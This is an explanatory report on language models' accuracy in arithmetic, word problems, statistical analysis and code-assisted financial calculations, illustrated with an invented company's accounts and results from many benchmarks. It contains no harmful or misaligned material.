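For the forecast, which contains one zero, the estimates are 88% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because load explains only about 40% to 65% of the variation in the models' results. GPT-5.4 performed about as well when the problem was shown as an image as when it was typed. In separate checks, the models read the numbers almost perfectly, so most of the errors came from the multiplication.

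Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, did far better than the other models. It made no mistakes in the original test, which went up to five digits by five. Balter and colleagues had to extend the test to longer numbers to find its limit, and it began making mistakes at a load of about 360, on products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Gemini also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for a set of problems that they finished in minutes. It differs from them in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from the extra writing.

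Gemini 3.1 Pro could still multiply two nine-digit numbers, which takes 81 single-digit products. This result also counts against a stronger claim by Patil and colleagues, that models face a hard architectural constraint when adding up such products. They asked seven older models, including GPT-4o Mini, to work step by step through sums such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, regardless of model size. A model that writes down a running total only has to add one product at a time.

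By June 2026, more models could multiply long numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated on 15 June 2026, gives each model seven multiplications five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

This test is much weaker than Balter and colleagues' because it used only one pair of numbers at each size and did not record how much reasoning each model used. The largest pair, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a familiar pattern that models may have seen in training. In the 2025 version, no model got that product right, but the answer key was wrong because the software had rounded it. Some of the improvement since then may come from correcting the key.

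These results all predate GPT-6 Astra. They may depend on the wording of the request. Sato asked one mid-sized Qwen2.5 model the same multiplications in five ways, and the largest number it could handle without mistakes ranged from 26 to 43.

### Division

Growth rates, margins and discounted values all require division. For example, the company's net margin in year 2 is 4,268 ÷ 53,918. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a form of long division that estimates each digit of the answer from the leading digits, lowers the estimate if it is too high, and carries the remainder to the next digit.

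For the margin, 53,918 doesn't go into 42,680, so the first decimal place is 0. The next step divides 426,800. The leading digits, 42 and 5, suggest 8, but 8 × 53,918 is 431,344, which is too much, so the digit is 7, with a remainder of 49,374. Adding a zero gives 493,740. The leading digits, 49 and 5, suggest 9, which is right. The margin is 0.079, or 7.9%.

In long division, each digit of the answer takes an estimate, a multiplication, a comparison and a subtraction, and sometimes a second attempt. Ni calls division the hardest elementary operation for this reason, and says that a model can hardly do it in a single pass without a long chain of thought. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a transformer's accuracy fell from 57.2% when the number being divided had three digits to 21.6% with four digits and 19.1% with five. Models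 with more layers were more accurate.

Division suits language models in one way, because it produces the highest digit first, which is also the order in which they write numbers. In that study, reversing the order of the answer's digits helped with multiplication but made division worse.

The remainder can still create a long chain of dependence. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained models to divide whole numbers by 3 in different number bases. The models needed several times fewer examples in bases 6 and 12 than in bases 8, 10, 16 and 20. Because 6 and 12 are multiples of 3, the remainder at each step depends only on the current digit, whereas in base 10 it depends on every digit so far. The operation is the same in every base, so this is fairly direct evidence that dependence on distant digits makes arithmetic harder to learn. It also supports Wei's point that the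 way people write a problem can create such dependence.

An error late in the division of 4,268 by 53,918 would not change a margin quoted as 7.9%. A growth rate carries a different risk because calculating it starts with a subtraction. Ni reports that when the result should be negative, models often give the right amount without the minus sign, which would turn a 5% fall in sales into 5% growth.

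Discounting needs both multiplication and division. To find today's value of a payment due in ten years at 8% a year, a model has to calculate 1.08¹⁰, about 2.159, and then divide the payment by the result. If it multiplies year by year and writes 1.08² as 1.1764 instead of 1.1664, every later power is too high and the calculated present value is about 0.9% too low.

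## Word problems, algebra and advanced mathematics

In the examples so far, someone had already decided what to calculate. Analysts' questions usually come in words, and the model has to find the equation itself. Suppose an analyst asks how much inventory the invented company bought in year 2. Inventory rose from 5,300 to 5,720, and cost of sales was 35,187. Opening inventory plus purchases, minus the cost of the goods sold, equals closing inventory. If x stands for purchases, then

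5,300 + x − 35,187 = 5,720

and x is 35,607. The sum is easy for a model that knows to add closing inventory to cost of sales and subtract opening inventory. If it swaps the two inventories it gets 34,767, and repeating the addition will not reveal the mistake.

### From a story to a sum

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, divide solving a word problem into four stages. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The first stage drops the story and keeps its structure, which is a quantity produced, two quantities used up, and a price. The second plans the operations, (x − y − z) × u. The third puts in the numbers, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and the fourth calculates the answer, 18.

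Qu and Gomes looked for these stages inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, by training small classifiers on its vectors at the position just before the answer. By layer 22, the classifiers could no longer identify which names and objects the story had mentioned. The numbers from the problem became readable at layer 40, and the answer emerged after that. Classifiers were unsuitable for finding the plan, because a plan can take several equivalent forms and so has no single right label. Instead, they used activation patching, swapping vectors between problems that differed by one operation, and placed the plan at about layer 36. The model therefore selects its operations before it brings in the numbers.

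A model does badly on these problems when it has to answer at once. Llama-3.3-70B got 24.1% of them right when it answered immediately and 95.0% when it wrote out the steps.

### School problems and their altered versions

The problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark from 2021 with more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. A harder benchmark, MATH, uses high-school competition problems. The best score on MATH was 6.2% when it appeared and over 90% by January 2025, according to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

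By then, leading models had levelled off at about 95% on GSM8K, partly because some of its questions are faulty. In a random sample of 300, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 as contradictory or unclear and corrected the official answer to another. One question began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. On the remaining 274, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made seven mistakes, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made two, and o3-mini made one.

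Because GSM8K is public, models may also have seen its questions in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

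| Version of the 100 questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 95.0% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| New names and numbers | 94.9% | 92.7% | 80.7% |
| Two extra conditions | 88.0% | 94.0% | 37.5% |
| Irrelevant clause | 63.1% | 77.4% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. The effect of changing the names and numbers in a question is weak evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 open models. Fifty versions of one hard question are likely to be hard for the same reason, so they do not count as fifty separate pieces of evidence. After accounting for this, the researchers found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight models. The new versions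 also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of the eight. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more arithmetic errors in word problems as the numbers grew.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clause, which had reduced accuracy the most. Qu and Gomes tested their own version, which lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with written steps from 95.0% to 78.0%. Patching showed that the clause corrupted the plan of operations, while the other stages still worked. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads that counteract the clause corrected 51% of the failed problems, although doubling the output of a similar number of random heads corrected 19%. In the inventory question, such a clause might be "the company still owed suppliers 5,260 at the year end". A model that subtracted this amount would get purchases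 wrong even if its arithmetic was correct.

Later models handle distractions better. Golsefid (2026) used the same 100 questions in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.0% of the originals right and scored 96.6% with irrelevant sentences added, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered questions. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. The added sentences may have been less distracting than those in GSM-Symbolic, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

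Golsefid also found that the three stronger models, all commercial and including o4-mini, flagged impossible premises in questions only 7% to 8% of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and returned a number. All four models in the study, however, flagged missing essential information at least 92% of the time.

Good average scores can also hide unstable answers, which Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class as a robustness problem. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark for GPT-5.5, and by at most 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But each model did better on some questions and worse on others. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell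 by an average of 26.2 points on the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Where accuracy dropped sharply, 61.6% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and turning it on removed some of the instability.

The questions also become harder when the model has to look up the facts. *GSM-Agent* (2025) removed the facts from GSM8K problems and gave models tools to search for them. GPT-5 got 66.8% right and o3 got 68.5%, although both could do the mathematics easily.

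### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

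On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

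These results show that some published limits no longer hold. The best models clearly can reason logically, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested in 2024, since nobody had written down a solution to these problems for them to copy. Following more than eight steps in sequence is no longer a general problem for language models either, although Public Accountant's *Why AI still flunks the accounting numbers*, a trade article from early 2026, attributes to Salesforce's technology chief the view that they struggle with it. But neither result shows how often a model gets a routine sum wrong.

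### Everyday calculations

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested this in *The ORCA Benchmark* with 500 questions of the kind people take to an online calculator, on subjects including finance, health, physics and statistics. In October 2025 they put every question to five chatbots through their ordinary interfaces. They counted an answer as right only if, after rounding, it matched every digit displayed by the website Omni Calculator. Four of the seven researchers work for Omni, which has an interest in showing that people still need calculators.

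| Chatbot, October 2025 | All 500 questions | 43 finance questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ChatGPT-5 (free version) | 49.4% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 41.9% |

Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7% of the errors, and calculation mistakes for 33.4%. The chatbots chose the wrong formula in 13.4% of cases and made a wrong assumption in 11.8%.

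Some of these errors were very small. One problem was to calculate the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT's answer of $53,908.65 was 0.03% too high, and DeepSeek's was $1.82 too low. Both are within a 1% tolerance, but neither is accurate enough for a bank statement.

At least one of the errors was really a difference of convention. The question asked how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 saved would have at age 67 after adding $500 a month and earning 7% a year, compounded annually. Omni's answer, $1,009,919.76, treats each year's savings as $6,000 paid in at the end of the year. Grok's answer, $1,056,211.38, is correct to the cent if the $6,000 is paid in at the start of the year. The question did not say which convention to use. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip in calculating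 40,000 × 1.07³², but that slip would change the result by only $48. Financial ratios raise the same difficulty, since return on equity can use either average or closing equity.

ORCA therefore measures agreement with one calculator's conventions as well as arithmetic. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so its scores do not estimate GPT-6 Astra's performance.

### Why theorems and routine sums come apart

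An article in Public Accountant describes a similar contrast. Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, gave 21 models a set of spreadsheet and logic tasks in 2025 and called the results "very fractured and inconsistent". Within months, AI models were helping to solve open problems from Erdős's list. The article attributes this contrast to mathematical research thriving on creative leaps, while in accounting every step must follow from the last. But proofs have the same requirement, and a single false step can ruin one. Four other explanations are worth considering.

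The first is that a computer can verify a proof. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the errors a model makes along the way don't end up in the finished proof. An ordinary chatbot answer gets no such check before it reaches the user. This can't explain everything, because the Olympiad models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and people checked the unit distance result. Lean also needs a precise statement. It could confirm that 35,607 solves the inventory equation, but not that the equation describes the company's purchases.

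A second explanation is that a mathematician can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is only 1%, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one proof. But a set of accounts is correct only if every figure is right, and a model that gets each of 500 figures right 99% of the time has a 0.7% chance of getting them all right. Failed attempts at famous problems also attract little attention, so headlines exaggerate how reliably models prove theorems. Benchmarks count failures, though, so this cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath.

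Effort has the most direct evidence, since written reasoning greatly improved Llama-3.3-70B's score on word problems and GPT-5.2's score on spreadsheet questions. A model may work for hours on a theorem, while a free chatbot usually answers a savings question in seconds, so part of the contrast comes from the difference in working time.

The fourth explanation is training, because mathematics supplies many problems whose answers software can check and reward. On its own, this explanation would predict excellent arithmetic, since a sum is even easier to check than a proof. It better explains errors of convention, such as assuming that savings arrive at the start of the year when the user meant the end, because software cannot check by calculation what the user meant.

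The contrast between results on theorems and on everyday sums is also less sharp than it looks, because the results come from different systems at different dates. A fair comparison would test one model on both kinds of problem, with the same time and tools.

### How reliable is a chain of steps?

Suppose each step of a calculation is right with probability p, regardless of what happens in the other steps. Two steps are then both right with probability p × p, and for n steps

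chance that all n steps are right = p^n

| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% | 95.1% |

Making errors ten times rarer allows about ten times as many steps for the same reliability.

Mirzadeh and colleagues cited this kind of exponential decline as a sign that language models are inherently unreliable in complex reasoning. On that view, the Riemann proof should have been nearly impossible. If a model had a 99.99% chance of getting each of the 76,000 lines right and nobody corrected its errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 2,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and stay uncorrected, and either assumption can fail.

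Errors with a common cause are not independent. If a model misunderstands a rounding rule, it may fail every step that uses the rule and get all the others right. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever fall in the same calculation, to 99%, if the steps all succeed or fail together. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, as happens when a model keeps a company's books for months.

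A second model is not an independent check either. In ORCA, Claude and DeepSeek tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.65 (0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect match). Together with their overall scores, this implies that both were wrong on about 42% of the questions, compared with 26% if their errors had been independent. Comparing their answers can still help, because two wrong answers often differ. Both were wrong on the weekly compounding question, but Claude gave $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45, so a careful user would have noticed that something was wrong.

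Checking changes the value of p. Suppose a check finds and corrects a share c of the wrong steps, but also spoils a share f of the right ones. Then

new p = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c

If p, the chance of getting a single step right, is 0.99 and the check corrects 90% of errors without introducing new ones, p rises to 0.999. The chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from 60.5% to 95.1%. But if the check also makes 1% of the right steps wrong, p falls to 0.9891 and the chance of getting all 50 right falls to 57.8%, which is lower than without the check.

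A model that reviews its own work can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Vendrow and colleagues asked an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737. It then reasoned that a school cannot hire a fraction of a bus, rounded up a number that was already whole, and answered 738. On similar questions where the right answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

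## Statistical analysis

Whether the invented company's sales are growing or only fluctuating is a statistical question. Answering it requires choosing a method, checking that the data meet its assumptions, computing the result and interpreting it. The computation rarely goes wrong when it is done with code, and most of the errors that researchers still find come from the other three steps.

### Computing in the text alone

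The table splits the company's recent revenue, in millions of dollars, into six invented quarters. The time column counts quarters from the middle of the period.

| Quarter | Sales | Minus average | Squared | Time | Time × difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 1, Q3 | 12.2 | −0.9 | 0.81 | −2.5 | 2.25 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 12.5 | −0.6 | 0.36 | −1.5 | 0.90 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 12.9 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
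| Year 2, Q2 | 13.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 13.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 14.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | 78.6 | 0.0 | 2.36 | 0.0 | 6.40 |

The standard deviation measures how far the figures typically lie from their average, 13.1. A regression fits the straight line closest to the figures. Its slope is the total of the last column divided by 17.5, the total of the squared times.

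standard deviation = √(2.36 / 5) = 0.687

slope = 6.40 / 17.5 = 0.366

Sales therefore rose by about $366,000 a quarter. The standard deviation takes six squares, two divisions and a square root, and the slope takes another twelve products and a division. These calculations are easy when the figures have one decimal place. In exact dollars, every difference from the average would have six digits, and according to Balter and colleagues' curves, GPT-5.4 has almost no chance of multiplying numbers of that length correctly without tools.

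Textbooks also give a shortcut that squares the sales themselves. The squares add up to 1,032.02, and subtracting six times the squared average, 1,029.66, leaves the same 2.36. Like profit, this is a small difference between large numbers, so a small error in either number can change it a lot. If a model writes 13.4² as 178.56 instead of 179.56, the difference drops to 1.36 and the standard deviation to 0.52, which is 24% too low.

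In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5, on calculations with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. The models were excellent at addition and averages. On multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, no model without extended reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how many digits were correct before the first error. Reasoning models did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. The researchers could not rule out that the commercial models used tools anyway, so their scores without tools may be lower.

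An average is easier than a standard deviation because it needs only additions and one division by a small number. Kreitner and colleagues also show mathematically why storing numbers on circles, as in the helix described earlier, suits addition but not multiplication. To multiply, a model has to combine information from many circles at once, which takes the same work as long multiplication.

### Choosing a method and checking its assumptions

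Many statistical tests produce a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect. Each test has conditions, such as a minimum sample size or data that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the data don't meet these conditions, the p-value can be misleading.

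*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) used an early benchmark called StatQA to test how well models choose statistical methods. Models were given 1,163 questions with a description of each data column, including whether it was normally distributed. They had to name the right columns and every suitable method, but did no calculation. GPT-4o got 44.2% right, and 64.8% when also given a worked example and rules for when each method applies. Three postgraduate statistics students, given similar reference material, scored 53.4% on a sample of 117 questions.

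The students mostly confused one type of problem with another. The models usually identified the type of problem but chose methods whose assumptions the data did not meet, even when they had the rules.

Later benchmarks let models run the analysis. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has 404 questions on 18 topics, 198 of them with a dataset, and gives models 35 ready-made statistical functions to call. GPT-5.1 got 68.6% right overall. Every model did worse on the questions with a dataset. Typical errors were misreading a p-value and looking for outliers when the question called for comparing variances.

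The researchers attribute most of the differences between models to weak statistical ability rather than trouble with the software. Their evidence is thin, because it comes from 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 missed and Qwen2.5-72B got right. Many of DeepSeek-V3's errors also depended on the setup, since its score on the questions with data rose from 53.5% to 85.4% when the researchers ran it in a different agent framework, the software that organises a model's steps and tool calls.

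In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built 425 tasks closer to an analyst's real work, using published economics and biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. For each task, the model received a question and a dataset, wrote and ran code in the statistics language R, and reported a p-value and a conclusion.

| GPT-5.4 | 203 easier tasks | 222 harder tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct conclusion | 92.9% | 58.3% |
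| Correct conclusion and p-value close to the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

The harder tasks need specialised methods or contain deliberate faults in the data. Each task has only two possible conclusions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The accepted range for the p-value is wide enough that rounding cannot explain the low scores. If the reference value is 0.03, for example, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 passes. Some of the marking may still be too strict, because the benchmark compares each answer with a single reference analysis and statisticians can sometimes defend more than one method.

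Arithmetic caused almost none of the failures that Miao and colleagues examined in detail. They trained a small open model, Fisher-R1-7B, on simulated tasks with known answers, but it still failed 213 of the 425 tasks. It set up the wrong statistical model or study design in 78 of these failures and mishandled faulty data in 65. It never miscalculated a p-value after setting up the analysis correctly. A version twice the size scored 33.0% on the harder tasks by the stricter measure, slightly above GPT-5.4, so this kind of training helps.

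A lack of textbook knowledge does not explain GPT-5.4's scores either. It scored 87.6% on 1,000 text-only textbook questions in *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with newer models. On 900 proof tasks from recent research papers, it scored 61.7%, with another model awarding partial credit. GPT-5.4 knows much more statistics than it applies when it has to work out from a dataset which part of that knowledge is relevant.

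### Correct code, wrong conclusion

A model can run correct code on the six quarters and still give a misleading estimate of the company's typical quarterly sales. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true average, of 12.4 to 13.8. But it treats the six figures as independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and these figures rise every quarter. The latest, 14.0, is already above the range, and the fitted line gives 14.4 for the next quarter.

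Two rising series also look related even when they are not. Suppose the company spent 500, 520, 550, 570, 590 and 600 thousand dollars on advertising in the same quarters. The correlation with sales is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but the correlation between the quarterly changes is zero. Sales rose by 0.4 both in the quarter when advertising rose most and in the quarter when it rose least. Even a strong correlation between the changes would not show whether advertising raised sales or the company based its advertising budget on expected sales.

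GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in *QRData*, an early benchmark. Among questions that needed no data analysis, it correctly answered 89% of the statistical ones but only about half that share of the causal ones. One question required it to identify the causal relation between two nerve disorders. It calculated conditional probabilities, as planned, but answered incorrectly because these measure association, not cause.

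Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models for such errors in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, using 75 simulated datasets with known causes. The title refers to hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and drownings. Letting the models run code raised GPT-4.1's score from 25.2% to 37.3%, but raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini only from 40.7% to 43.0%. Guidance in the question made a bigger difference. With code, o4-mini scored 56.7% on the questions with the most guidance, such as which hidden factor to adjust for, and 32.8% on those with none. However, an analyst who already knew which factor to mention would need less help from the model.

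Brand names also misled some models. In a further test, Du and colleagues gave models data on the health effects of a drink and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time, including when the data showed harm.

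All these models are at least a year and a half old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. GPT-5.1 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini both got 73.3% of the 30 causal questions in StatABench right, so those questions may not measure progress.

### Trends, seasons, outliers and peers

The company's sales rise by 0.37 a quarter along the fitted line and typically lie 0.07 away from it, so the trend is much larger than the noise. Seasonality is harder to judge because the data include the third and fourth quarters twice but the first and second only once. Fitting a line with a separate level for each season would mean estimating five values from six figures. A careful analyst would ask for more data, or compare the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which shows growth of 12%.

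Researchers can test these skills with artificial series whose properties they know. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) describes such tests, with questions on trends, seasonality, noise, anomalies and comparisons between two series. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and Nan, 2026) found that language models are weaker on local features of a series than on its overall shape. A model is therefore more likely to miss one unusual quarter than a general rise. The paper also found that written reasoning helps substantially.

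A single unusual quarter can change the slope a lot. Typing 13.4 as 31.4, for example, raises it from 0.37 to 0.88. A model may also notice outliers and still let them distort the result. In one of Miao and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to its purity. It identified a few extreme values but ran an ordinary regression anyway, and reported a relationship that those values had created. A test that used only the order of the values found no relationship. An analyst should therefore check how the model handled outliers, as well as whether it found any.

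Comparing many companies also raises the risk of false alarms. If an analyst runs independent tests for unusual growth on 20 competitors at the 0.05 threshold, and none is unusual, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Du and colleagues gave models a similar problem, using real data on men's and women's success rates for research grants across Dutch academic disciplines. Every model reported either gender bias or a statistical paradox, but no discipline showed evidence of bias after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

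### How well models state their uncertainty

A forecast needs a range as well as a central figure. For a regression, the usual 95% range is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/17.5)

Here s is the typical distance from the line (0.07), n is the number of quarters (6), d is the new quarter's distance from the middle of the period (3.5), and t is a multiplier that depends on n (2.78). For the next quarter this gives 14.38 ± 0.26, or about 14.1 to 14.6. The range allows for scatter around the line and for error in fitting it, but it assumes that sales will keep growing at the same rate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

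A model can also state a range without calculating it, and such ranges tend to be too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models, including GPT-4o mini, on 500 estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges meant to be 99% certain contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty barely helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90% and 64% when it was 99%.

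Epstein and colleagues corrected this with conformal prediction, which widens the ranges according to past errors. An analyst with 19 old forecasts who wants 90% certainty would measure how far each outcome fell outside its range, using negative distances for outcomes inside the range. The analyst would then widen both ends of every new range by the 18th smallest distance. In the study, this method brought 99% ranges to almost exactly 99% coverage. It works only if new cases resemble the old ones, so it may fail for a company that is changing quickly.

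In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics and give a probability distribution for each. Of these, 61 were finance questions drawn from a database of company funding. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five randomly chosen records. But on the finance questions, adding o4-mini's estimate to five records gave a better answer than the records alone 69.6% of the time.

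The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Neither study tested 2026 models or company sales forecasts, but both suggest that an analyst should not use a model's stated confidence to decide which of its estimates to check.

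## Handing the calculation to code or a spreadsheet

Suppose an analyst asks a model what the invented company is worth if its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, grows by 3% a year for ever. The model writes a line of code:

`(5518 - 3700) * (1 + 0.03) / (0.09 - 0.03)`

An ordinary computer runs the line and returns 31,209, and the model uses that number in its reply. If the code fails, the model reads the error message and can try again.

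This removes digit errors, but the computer does only the calculation. The model chose both cash figures, the formula and a 9% discount rate that the analyst never mentioned.

### With and without tools

Two papers published in 2023, *PAL* by Gao and colleagues and *Program of Thoughts* by Chen and colleagues, established the method of having the model write a program for each question and a computer run it. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reran the second paper's method with GPT-4 on questions about financial reports and got 69.38%, compared with a reported 74%. Later systems added steps around the program. For example, the system in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) searches documents for the figures, chooses between written steps and code, and checks and repairs the code. Wrong computation had caused 38.8% of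 the errors in its simpler base system, so exact arithmetic could not have fixed most of them. Current agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, can use a whole computer, including a web browser and spreadsheet software.

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) compared written steps with Python programs on the same finance problems. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2% of the reference answer. The hard problems need about ten operations on average and the easy ones fewer than two.

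| Model | Hard, written steps | Hard, program | Easy, written steps | Easy, program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 83.6% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| o3-mini | 77.3% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5% | 61.8% | 83.5% | 74.9% |

Code helped most on long calculations, and it helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than the reasoning models. QwQ, a small reasoning model, did worse with code than without it.

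Code can run without errors and still apply the wrong fee rule. In one of the problems, a hedge fund turns $120 million into $162 million in a year. It charges 2% of the final value, then 20% of any remaining gain above a 5% "hurdle". The investor's net return is $32.21 million. Some real funds take the 20% from the whole remaining gain once they have passed the hurdle, and a program written that way would also run without errors but give $31.01 million.

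Tang and colleagues also sorted 80 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers from the program tests. On the hard problems, 35% involved the wrong formula, 20% a misunderstanding of the question and 7.5% the wrong input figures. They classed the other 37.5% as calculation errors, a category that covers rounding, unit conversions, percentage formats and signs. These errors can occur even when a computer does the sums, because the model still decides how to handle each of these when it writes the program.

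Code helps little if a model cannot read the figures. In *FinMMR* (2025), which asks finance questions about images, models averaged 37.64% when they wrote programs and 36.20% when they wrote out the steps. On the easier questions from that benchmark, *FinAcumen* (2026) raised a small model's score from 59.17% to 74.08% by adding a set of tools, and to 81.67% by also supplying lessons from earlier problems.

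Giving a model a calculator can make it less accurate. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model a calculator for school word problems with large numbers. The model corrected 10 wrong answers but got 219 wrong that it had previously got right.

One way to reduce the risk is to stop the model from writing a new formula each time. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators in advance, and a model with eight billion weights only filled in values from the notes. The small model got 86.73% right this way, compared with 69.46% when it produced the answer itself. Removing the worked examples and the descriptions of each calculator's fields and units lowered the score by 7.55 points. A finance team could do the same with its standard ratios, checking each formula once and letting the model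 supply only the inputs.

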